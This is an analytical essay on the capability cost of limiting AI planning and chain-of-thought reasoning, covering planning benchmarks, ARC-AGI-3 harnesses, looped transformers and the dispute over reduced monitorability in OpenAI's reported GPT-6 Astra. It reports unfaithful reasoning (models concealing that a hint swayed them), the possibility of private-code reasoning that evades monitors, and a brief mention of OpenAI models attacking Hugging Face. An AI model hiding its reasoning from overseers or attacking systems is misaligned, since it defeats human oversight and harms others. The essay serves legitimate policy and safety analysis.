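These results depend on several assumptions. The network stores numbers with a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, which is just enough to count positions. To show that a chain adds power, Merrill and Sabharwal slightly generalize how the network rescales its internal values and idealize attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier tokens. In their model, each lookup gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and none to the rest, and a token can't look itself up. The claim that a model without a chain can't do the same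 work rests on standard but unproven conjectures in complexity theory. The theorems show that suitable network weights exist, but training may not find them.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to track an object with 60 possible orientations, such as a twelve-sided die, through a series of rotations. The order of the rotations matters, so a model can't get the answer by counting how often each one occurs. Without a chain of thought, networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers kept track for about 8, 30 and 110 rotations, however long the series was. Models that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were always right, even after 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced that text with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing would give.

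The researchers also gave Qwen3 models the puzzle in words. With a full chain of thought, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without one, no model got above 3%. The models did just as badly without a chain on two easier versions of the puzzle, which a single pass could in theory solve completely. Much of the accuracy they lost without a chain was therefore due to how their developers had trained them, and training for quick answers could perhaps recover some of it.

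None of this theory is specifically about planning. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the length of its chain. Such a transformer could run a payroll program as well as a chess program. Following slips of paper that each name the next box to open takes many serial steps but involves no choices. A proof that a task needs a long chain therefore shows only that the model had room to search, not that it did search.

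### Stacking blocks and moving disks

Researchers have mostly looked for planning in models' behaviour, by giving them problems that seem to require it. In Blocksworld, the classic example, the solver has to rearrange stacks of lettered blocks into a given pattern, moving one block at a time and never taking a block from under another. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) attributes earlier models' failures to the need to track the stacks consistently over many steps and to recover when a move blocks a later one.

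Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview within weeks of its release, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). It solved 97.8% of problems with three to five blocks, compared with 62.6% for the best non-reasoning model they tested. When they disguised the same problems by giving the actions unrelated names, o1-preview solved 52.8%. On larger problems that needed at least 20 moves, it solved about 24%. A conventional planning program solved all of them almost instantly and at almost no cost. In 2024, reasoning had helped a great deal, but the model's performance still depended on familiar wording and short plans.

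The best-known negative result came the following summer, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made larger step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks has 2^N − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 32,767 for fifteen. Accuracy collapsed beyond about eight disks. As *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) recounts, the models also wrote fewer tokens once the puzzles became too hard for them, and non-reasoning models often did better on the easiest puzzles.

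Two replies found faults in the tests. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* points out that some of the puzzles had no solution. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which several models had to write a short program to solve the fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of listing every move. They did so with very high accuracy, in fewer than 5,000 tokens. The *Comment* also argues that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes an enormous number of moves, but each one follows from a simple rule.

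The programming test doesn't establish planning either, because the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise and the models had surely seen the program before. The most useful result comes from the original study, in which Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the solution method and asked them only to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same point. They therefore failed because they had trouble executing a long routine without a slip, not because they couldn't find a plan. This is a real weakness in a chain of thought, but it is weak evidence on whether the chain contains planning.

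### Models against planning programs

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a harder and better controlled test. They generated 360 new problems in eight families from a planning competition, including block stacking with up to 477 blocks, deliveries and warehouse puzzles. Each model received the rules in a formal language and had to produce a complete plan without using software. A program then checked every step. The researchers also replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

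| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Every model in the table that solved more than 20 problems is a reasoning model. Corrêa and colleagues think the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 probably came from training on problems that require reasoning. They didn't run GPT-5 with its reasoning off, so other improvements may have contributed. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote many more reasoning tokens when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536, as one would expect if the tokens helped it solve the problems.

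A model can produce a valid plan without comparing possible futures, which the definition of planning requires. Outsiders can read the Gemini models' reasoning, and in Blocksworld it often followed a well-known recipe of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom. This recipe always works and involves hardly any comparison of futures. The models did best in problem families where the same actions repeat. In one such family, about making and serving sandwiches, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 23.

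Sokoban is a better test of planning. The player pushes boxes around a warehouse, and no simple recipe works because pushing one box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 each solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, GPT-4.1 solved none, and the planning program Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Reasoning models seem to have gained some ability to search ahead, though less than their overall totals suggest. Gemini often recognized Sokoban even when every name was scrambled, so it may have drawn on similar puzzles in its training data.

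Asking for the shortest plan would make look-ahead harder to avoid. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) treats block stacking as a series of choices between paths that start at the same point, only one of which leads to the goal, so the correct first step depends on where each path ends. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and note that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest.

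The planners run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds, while the language models need clusters of specialized chips. If a rule stopped a model from planning, its developer could connect it to a planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tests a system in which language models translate a problem into a formal description that planning software can use. With GPT-5.4, the system solved every problem in three of four sets and more than 90% in the fourth, far more than GPT-5.4 did alone. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the system. This counts against premise 3 for problems that somebody can describe formally, such as scheduling deliveries, but few people could write down the rules and goal of making a particular customer happy.

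### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games with no written rules, made by ARC Prize, an organization that builds tests of general reasoning. The player sees only a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who were new to the game.

Models did very poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark when it came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

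That score was obtained with OpenAI's adapter, not the standard harness, the software ARC Prize normally uses to connect a model to the games. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the popular comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%, which Raschka also makes, is between Astra with the adapter and Sol without it. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for every effort setting.

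| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's adapter | Cost, standard harness (nearest $1,000) | Cost, OpenAI's adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
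| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the adapter, turning reasoning off lowered Astra's score by about three points. Without a thinking phase, the model still worked out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games and completed nearly all of them efficiently. Remembering what had happened earlier in the game mattered far more than thinking before each move. The same was true of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled its score.

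With its effort set to none, Astra could still deliberate through its moves, as other agents do through their tool calls. The run also cost more than any other with the adapter, so the model can't have been saving much computation. It may have done more work in visible text or in extra moves. Another possible explanation is that Astra repeats some of its layers, according to reports examined in the next section.

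These games provide the clearest behavioural evidence of planning. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Trial and error would have used more. Its notes listed object positions and inferred rules, followed by ordered moves, such as extending one mechanism, retracting another and then shortening the first. In a separate setup where it could run code, Astra wrote its own planners and search algorithms. For a maze with guards, it built a route-finder, then added combat rules and a model of the patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. This fits the full definition of planning because Astra compared possible futures against a goal.

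Planning can also move out of the model. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against its observations and plan inside it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% with this harness and 13% without. Engineers can read such a program, so a regulator that banned planning inside the network might still allow it. But the model still has to invent the program, and someone has to decide whether a search the model wrote for itself counts as the model's own planning.

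By December the scores had risen a little further. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. But the games don't require very long plans. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), based on recordings of people thinking aloud as they played, notes that players can understand many of the mechanisms from changes they see directly, and suggests that future versions could demand longer plans with more subgoals that depend on one another. ARC Prize adds that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the world.

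### Planning inside a single pass

Researchers can't tell from a model's behaviour where planning happens, but they can look inside some networks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model with no extended reasoning. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". Features that represent "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit".

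When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted the idea of "green", it wrote a line leading up to "green". So the model had picked an ending first, and the ending shaped the words before it. This is planning on a tiny scale, with more than one candidate and a goal that the line had to meet. However, Anthropic reports that the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

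Chess allows a stricter test because looking ahead has a clear meaning there. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network from Leela Chess Zero. The program normally combines this network with a search through possible moves, but they used the network alone, which picks a move in one pass. On difficult puzzles, they disturbed the network's activity one square at a time. This harmed its choice of move unusually badly when the square was the one where its best line of play would send a piece on its following turn. A simple program that read the network's internal state could also predict that later move with 92% accuracy. The network was evidently representing the later move and using it to choose the current one.

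In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on positions and moves from 10 million games, which Stockfish, a very strong conventional chess program, had scored. In each position, the transformer estimated the value of every legal move and played the move with the highest estimate, with no search written by programmers. It reached a rating of 2895, well within the grandmaster range, in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

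Ruoss and colleagues didn't look for planning inside their network, so it may look ahead as Leela's does, or it may have learned a huge number of good rules of thumb. Stockfish searched when it scored the training positions, and training on those scores gave the network much of the benefit of search without a search procedure written into it. A developer under a limit on planning could try the same approach by letting one system plan without restriction and training another on its choices. That probably wouldn't satisfy anyone worried about learned goals, since the second network might start to look ahead too.

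These cases show that capping or removing the chain of thought wouldn't remove all planning. The remaining planning would probably be short-range, though, since a single pass has a limited number of layers and the examples cover only one line of verse and a few moves of chess. To choose a sequence of 50 actions in an unfamiliar setting, the model would need to store intermediate results and come back to them.

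### Whether the written steps do the work

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University and co-wrote the test of o1, has long been the most prominent critic of the idea that a chain of thought is reasoning. He and his colleagues argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) that a model learns to produce text that reads like someone working through a problem, and that this text can improve the answer without describing any procedure the model follows. When a model writes "wait" and goes back a step, it may only be imitating people who do that.

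Their best evidence comes from *Beyond Semantics* (2025), in which Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues trained small transformers on written records of a search algorithm solving mazes, each followed by the correct route. The trained models often found the right route even when the search record they wrote broke the algorithm's rules. Other models, trained with records swapped in from unrelated mazes, did about as well, and did better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze. If irrelevant search records work as well as real ones, a record that looks like planning is poor evidence that the model planned.

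*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a related problem in large models. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. In most of these cases, a reader of the chain would have been wrong about why the model gave its answer.

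The best reply to the sceptics comes from He and colleagues, who let reasoning models finish thinking about mathematics problems, tampered with the reasoning text and then made the models answer at once. Replacing the text with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. Larger models could answer more of the MATH-500 problems without the text, but the share of problems that depended on it stayed about the same.

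That experiment shows that the answer depends on the text, but not that every step in the text was necessary. When the researchers cut the chain off partway, the model's accuracy rose roughly in line with how often the answer had already appeared. With half the chain, Qwen3-32B got 33% of the AIME problems right, and that half contained the answer for 38%. Shuffling the sentences made almost no difference, because the model could still find the one that gave the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the whole chain. A sceptic could reply that the model had worked out the answer some other way and that the researchers had only deleted the place where it wrote the answer down.

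The theory makes that reply hard to defend for long enough serial problems. A single pass can't track an unlimited number of rotations, so when a model gets them all right, the intermediate results must have gone through the text. He and colleagues prove, under assumptions like those of Merrill and Sabharwal, that if a chain raises accuracy above what a fixed number of passes can reach, its steps must build on one another. Filler can't replace those steps, because it adds tokens for the network to process in parallel but no new results to build on. However, the proof doesn't require the text to be readable or accurate about the model's reasoning, so a model could carry its intermediate results in a private code.

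Most of the findings on both sides are therefore compatible. Taking a hint doesn't require a long calculation, so a model can do it within a single pass without the hint appearing in its chain of thought. The small mazes may have been easy enough for a transformer to solve while it wrote out the route, regardless of what it had written before. But when a problem needs hundreds of dependent steps, a model has to work through them in its chain of thought unless its network is deeper than usual. The sceptics are right that an observer can't identify planning just by reading a chain of thought, and a regulator who tried to enforce a limit that way would miss some planning and report some that hadn't happened.

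### Which limit would forbid what

Written reasoning and planning can occur together or separately, and the two obvious kinds of limit would restrict different things.

| Combination | Example | Would a strict cap on written reasoning affect it? | Would a ban on planning affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without planning | Writing down an object's orientation after each of 128 rotations | Yes | No |
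| Planning without written reasoning | Choosing "rabbit" before writing the line that ends with it | No | Yes |
| Both | Listing a series of moves in an ARC-AGI-3 game before making them | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | Recalling the capital of France | No | No |

How much of the gain from reasoning depends on planning is largely determined by what counts as an action. Some of the largest measured gains are in competition mathematics. A model that tries one approach to a proof, finds that it fails and switches to another is comparing possible continuations against a goal. If steps in a proof count as actions, that is planning, and a ban on planning would remove much of the benefit. If only steps that change something outside the model count, a ban would preserve most of the gains in mathematics and mainly affect agents, whose users pay the most.

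Premise 3 is strongest for agents in unfamiliar settings, where Astra's notes and programs show it planning and no one has written down the rules a conventional planner would need. It is weakest for long routines that a model only has to carry out, and for formal problems that cheap software already solves. None of these experiments removed a model's planning while keeping the rest of its serial computation, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from planning rather than from the other computation.

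## Reasoning inside the network: the case of recurrent depth

A limit on reasoning could let a model deliberate as much as before and require only that it do so in text people can read, which sounds like a smaller sacrifice than deliberating less. Researchers asked developers for something close to this in July 2025. Fourteen months later, a news report said that OpenAI had improved GPT-6 Astra with a technique that moves some reasoning inside the network. This episode comes closest to showing how a developer treats a limit on the form of reasoning when it could gain by dropping it.

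### Running the same layers again

An ordinary model passes each token through its layers once. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some or all of its layers several times before it produces each token. Running a 20-layer network four times gives 80 sequential steps per token, but the network stores the parameters of only 20 layers. The second run starts from the first run's results, so it doesn't repeat the same computation.

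Reusing layers saves memory but not computation. Running a layer again takes as much computation as running a new one, so the looped network does about as much per token as an ordinary network with 80 layers. It also has to store separate intermediate results about the earlier text for each run of a layer.

Running the layers four times adds much less depth than a chain of thought does. If the 20-layer network writes 1,000 tokens before it answers, it can carry out up to 20,000 steps in sequence. To fit that many steps into one pass, it would have to run its layers 1,000 times.

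Looping also multiplies the number of steps the network gets from each token it writes. With four runs per token, it needs only 250 tokens to reach 20,000 steps. A cap that counted only tokens would therefore favour looped models, and a regulator who wanted to limit deliberation would have to count layers and runs as well. The looped model wouldn't necessarily do as well as one that writes more tokens, though, because written tokens also serve as memory.

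### Ouro and later experiments

The idea dates from 2018, but for years researchers tried it only in small models. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes a network of four layers run up to 12 times. Its accuracy followed a simple rule, where D is the total number of layers run:

Accuracy = α log(D) + β

Under this rule, each doubling of depth adds the same number of points, so going from 24 layers to 48 helps only as much as going from 4 to 8. On basic reasoning exercises, accuracy rose 1.19 times as fast with repeated layers as with new ones.

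Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, tried the design on a larger scale. Their Ouro models, from the Chinese company ByteDance and several universities, have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run their layers up to four times. After training on up to 7.7 trillion tokens, they matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. The larger Ouro model needs only a third of the memory of the 8-billion-parameter model, but it needs more computation, because running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes roughly as much as running 10 billion once.

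Ouro can save some computation by stopping early on easy tokens. After each run, a small added component called a gate gives a probability λ of stopping there. The chance of having stopped by run n is

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ)

and the model stops once this passes a threshold that its operator chooses. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the first three runs, the total is 20%, then 60%, then 92%. A threshold of 50% stops the model after two runs, and a threshold of 90% after three.

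The gate was hard to train. Later runs usually predict the next token a little better, so the gate assigns them higher probabilities. They then receive more of the training and improve further. Without intervention, the gate ends up selecting the last run every time. Zhu and colleagues prevented this by rewarding the gate for spreading its probabilities across the runs.

They also found that looping did not help a model store more facts. Looped and ordinary models both held about 2 bits per parameter, so a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters stores much less knowledge than an ordinary one with 4 billion. Looped models were better at combining the facts they had, as in questions that take several steps. Chains of thought help with the same kind of question, and the Ouro models the researchers tuned for reasoning still wrote them in addition to looping.

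A developer deciding whether to loop layers needs to know whether the same computation would be more useful in an ordinary network. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares the two using models that all run the same number of layers per token. Some of these models repeat a block two, four or eight times, and so have fewer distinct layers. If a repeated layer were worth as much as a new one, the looped models would perform as well as the ordinary ones.

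Results so far conflict. According to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), looped models predict text better than ordinary ones when both have the same number of parameters and the same data, but more looping makes the results worse when researchers pick the best model size and amount of data for each design. One team found that looping saved computation in sparse models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, and that the saving grew with scale. The team's data and design are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

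*SMELT* (2026) compares sparse models with equal computation per token. The looped version runs the middle half of its layers twice, so a 12-layer network makes 18 layer passes. To keep computation equal, the researchers made each layer narrower. They estimate that the looped design reaches the same pretraining loss with 6.8% to 18% less training compute.

That is a compute-equivalent gain of only about 1.07x to 1.22x, compared with Epoch AI's central estimate of 10x for reasoning models. This range may understate the benefit, because looping seems to help reasoning more than it helps text prediction, and OpenAI may have a better version than anyone has published. Even so, a developer that gave up recurrent depth would probably lose far less than one that gave up long reasoning.

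The gain also seems to level off quickly. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) treats the benefit of further runs as bounded. The developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026, chose two runs because a third added little and slowed training.

### From the 2025 appeal to GPT-6 Astra

In July 2025 about forty researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect people's ability to follow a model's written reasoning. The researchers asked developers to measure this ability, publish the results, and weigh them alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model. The group included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a safety research group, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing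 its work* (2026).

The appeal set no limit on looping or depth. Its authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, but they spoke for themselves, so the appeal did not commit any company to anything.

In December 2025, OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* that models are easier to monitor when they think for longer. A developer could therefore get the same quality with more readable reasoning by letting a smaller model think longer, but would have to pay for more computation on every answer.

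On September 1, 2026, two days before Astra's launch, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance and would make it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that the technique was recurrent depth and that the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Recurrent depth is commercially appealing because it can make a smaller, cheaper model perform better.

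*AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) also gives efficiency as the motive, at a time when many businesses were complaining about the cost of the best models. Kahn writes that the method reduces the computing power needed for each prompt. Since repeating a layer takes as much computation as running a new one, this can be true only if looping replaces a larger network or a longer chain of thought.

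Astra's tokens cost more than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Astra needs so many fewer of them that reaching the same coding score costs about 17% less. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that saving, if any, came from looping.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Adler's description overstates what the 2025 appeal asked for, but many researchers had clearly come to treat readable reasoning as a norm. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on models' written reasoning to reconstruct a July incident in which OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face.

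Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because rivals might copy OpenAI's looping, and loop more, if OpenAI gained from it. The Chinese news report *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (吕, 2026) says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already discussing similar techniques. It also quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who called for a law to stop laboratories from competing to lower their standards.

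In November the American company Thinking Machines released a small open looped model. Astra may not have influenced the release, since Ouro and Nanbeige had come out earlier.

Pachocki replied on September 2 that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought, and that the depth of its current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. If it were 100 layers, Astra could run up to 200, and Pachocki's statement would fit 50 layers run four times just as well as 200 ordinary layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops.

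A factor of two is much less than a chain of thought adds, but it could still matter. In He and colleagues' rotation experiment, each doubling of the number of layers nearly quadrupled the number of rotations a network could follow without writing anything down.

At the launch, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in some tests and called the decline serious, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

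| Claim about Astra | Source | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth | The Information | OpenAI has not officially confirmed or denied it |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable | OpenAI researchers, according to Kahn | Implies some looping, but OpenAI has given no details |
| The technique improved performance | The Information | Unconfirmed |
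| The technique lowered costs | Kahn and Hashim | Unconfirmed |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki | OpenAI's own statement, without exact figures |
| It is harder to monitor in some tests | OpenAI, according to Axios | Acknowledged |
| Looping is the reason | The Information | Pachocki attributes the general trend to other causes |

Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture, but three months later outsiders still didn't know what it was. On December 5, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) described Astra only as "reportedly" looped.

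### What models can do without writing

Looping and ordinary pretraining are both ways to get more reasoning out of a single pass. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), published three days after the launch, Pachocki wrote that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Some architectural changes also improved this kind of reasoning. Draganover collected further evidence and also found a strong correlation between base models' perplexity and what the finished models could do without written reasoning. Newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that perplexity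 is the cause.

However, there is a plausible reason for it. Textbooks often print results without the working, and a network that predicts such a result correctly has either memorized it or calculated it in one pass. Pretraining on enough of this text rewards calculation inside the network, whether or not the developer wants it.

Pachocki said in September that the decline in monitoring did not depend on changes in architecture, but the November study, which he co-wrote, lists architecture as one of the influences. Both claims can be right if looping adds to a decline that better pretraining would have caused anyway.

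Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are consistent with this. On the standard harness, it did much better at maximum effort than without a thinking phase, so writing out its reasoning still helped a good deal. But even without a thinking phase, it scored several times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol had two months earlier, so some of its improvement didn't depend on one. Better pretraining, looping and other training could all have contributed.

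A developer that accepted a cap on written reasoning would lose less each year, because its models could do more without writing their reasoning out. This change may be quick after the acceleration in pretraining in 2026. But the cap would also prevent less deliberation each year, because more of it would take place inside the network. Any money the developer moved into pretraining would speed this up.

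The longest serial problems will still need written reasoning or many more loops. Some research models run far more loops than Astra appears to, judging by Pachocki's figure. One model trained with up to 32 loops could use 64 when answering.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties oversight relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Their findings come from the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models, so the trend doesn't depend on whether the report about Astra is right.

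### A restraint that has held

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google said that it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. It broke this rule once by accident, when it applied a penalty meant for taking shortcuts to the written reasoning as well in one training run. Google concluded that the penalty had made the reasoning a worse guide to the model's behaviour, and cited the accident as an example of why it has the rule.

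OpenAI has a similar policy. It too accidentally graded written reasoning while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It disclosed the mistakes, found no clear harm and kept the policy. Pachocki traces the rule to o1-preview and says OpenAI hid that model's chain of thought mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training on it. These are the companies' own accounts, but both admitted lapses that outsiders would probably never have discovered, which makes the accounts more believable.

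If The Information is right, OpenAI kept this rule while loosening a different restraint on the same model. The obvious candidate explanation is that a developer gives up less by keeping the rule, since a difference in attitude between companies can't explain two choices by the same company. Grading the written reasoning would bring a developer little benefit. In Google's accident, the penalty didn't reliably reduce the shortcuts, and it damaged a tool that Google uses to study its own models. Keeping the rule therefore sacrifices almost nothing and may even help the developer, whereas giving up looping would mean a weaker or more expensive model.

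The available figures fit this explanation only loosely. *SMELT* estimates a saving of at most 18% of training compute, and TNW reports that OpenAI puts the compute needed to monitor its own systems at 20%. The percentages may not refer to the same total, but OpenAI seems willing to spend substantial compute on monitoring. DeepSeek also accepted slightly lower performance when it rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. In return, customers could read R1's reasoning, but DeepSeek achieved this by grading the text, which Google and OpenAI try to avoid.

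The wording of the restraint may matter as much as what developers give up by following it. Engineers can tell when they have broken a rule against grading written reasoning, because a developer either grades it or doesn't. Depth is a matter of degree, and models had been getting deeper for years before anyone objected. The 2025 appeal gave no maximum, so OpenAI could increase depth and still maintain that it had kept the reasoning readable. If developers had agreed on a limit, such as a maximum for layers multiplied by runs, it would at least be clear whether Astra exceeded it.

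One case can't show which explanation is right. It isn't certain that OpenAI gave anything up, because Astra may just have more ordinary layers. If Astra does loop, nobody outside the company can measure the gain, because they have no version without looping to compare it with. The appeal was also voluntary, and developers had no assurance that rivals would comply. A developer that ignored it might still obey a law that applied equally to its competitors.

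## Estimating the penalty for a developer that accepts limits

"Limiting planning" could mean at least four different rules, and a developer would lose something different under each.

| Limit | What it would forbid | Best evidence of the loss | Weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on written reasoning | Chains of thought above a certain length | Effort settings, and models tested with reasoning on and off | A developer under a cap would train its models for it |
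| Ban on reasoning training | Reinforcement learning that teaches long chains of thought | Epoch AI's comparisons of related models, such as GPT-4o and o1 | Few pairs of models, all from 2024 and 2025 |
| Cap on serial steps inside the network | More than a set number of layers multiplied by runs | Looped and ordinary research models with equal computation | Leading developers publish nothing comparable |
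| Ban on learned search | Any network that compares possible outputs against a goal | Almost none | Nobody can reliably tell which networks search |

To measure the penalty from the ban on learned search, researchers would need two models that differed only in whether they had learned to search. They don't know how to make such a pair, because training rewards good outputs however the network finds them, and researchers can explain only part of what a network does by looking inside it.

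The loss from that ban therefore can't be estimated even roughly, unlike the losses from the other three limits. If reasoning models gain mainly by keeping track of intermediate results, a developer might lose less from the ban than from a cap on writing. But a strict ban would also cover the planning that researchers have found in ordinary models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku choosing a rhyme before it writes the line, so the developer might have to give up more than its reasoning models.

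### From compute to months

A compute-equivalent gain is hard to picture, but it converts into time. Suppose leading developers use g times as much training compute each year, and a restricted developer spends as much as they do but lacks a technique worth a factor of G. Its model will be about as good as one that an unrestricted developer could train with 1/G of the compute. The leaders were using that amount t years ago, where g^t = G, so

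years behind = ln(G) / ln(g)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. With its central estimate of a tenfold gain from reasoning, the delay is ln(10) / ln(5) = 2.30 / 1.61 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

That delay applies to a developer that gives up both reasoning training and long thinking. Under Epoch AI's even split between the two, a developer that gives up only long thinking loses a factor of about 3.2, the square root of 10, which delays it by about 9 months. The table also gives delays for compute growth of 4x and 6x, the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval.

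| Gain given up | Delay at 4x growth | Delay at 5x growth | Delay at 6x growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x | 10 months | 9 months | 8 months |
| 10x | 20 months | 17 months | 15 months |
| 100x | 40 months | 34 months | 31 months |

The gain is by far the more uncertain of the two inputs. Epoch AI's estimates of it ranged from 1x to 100x, which at 5x annual growth implies a delay of zero to nearly three years.

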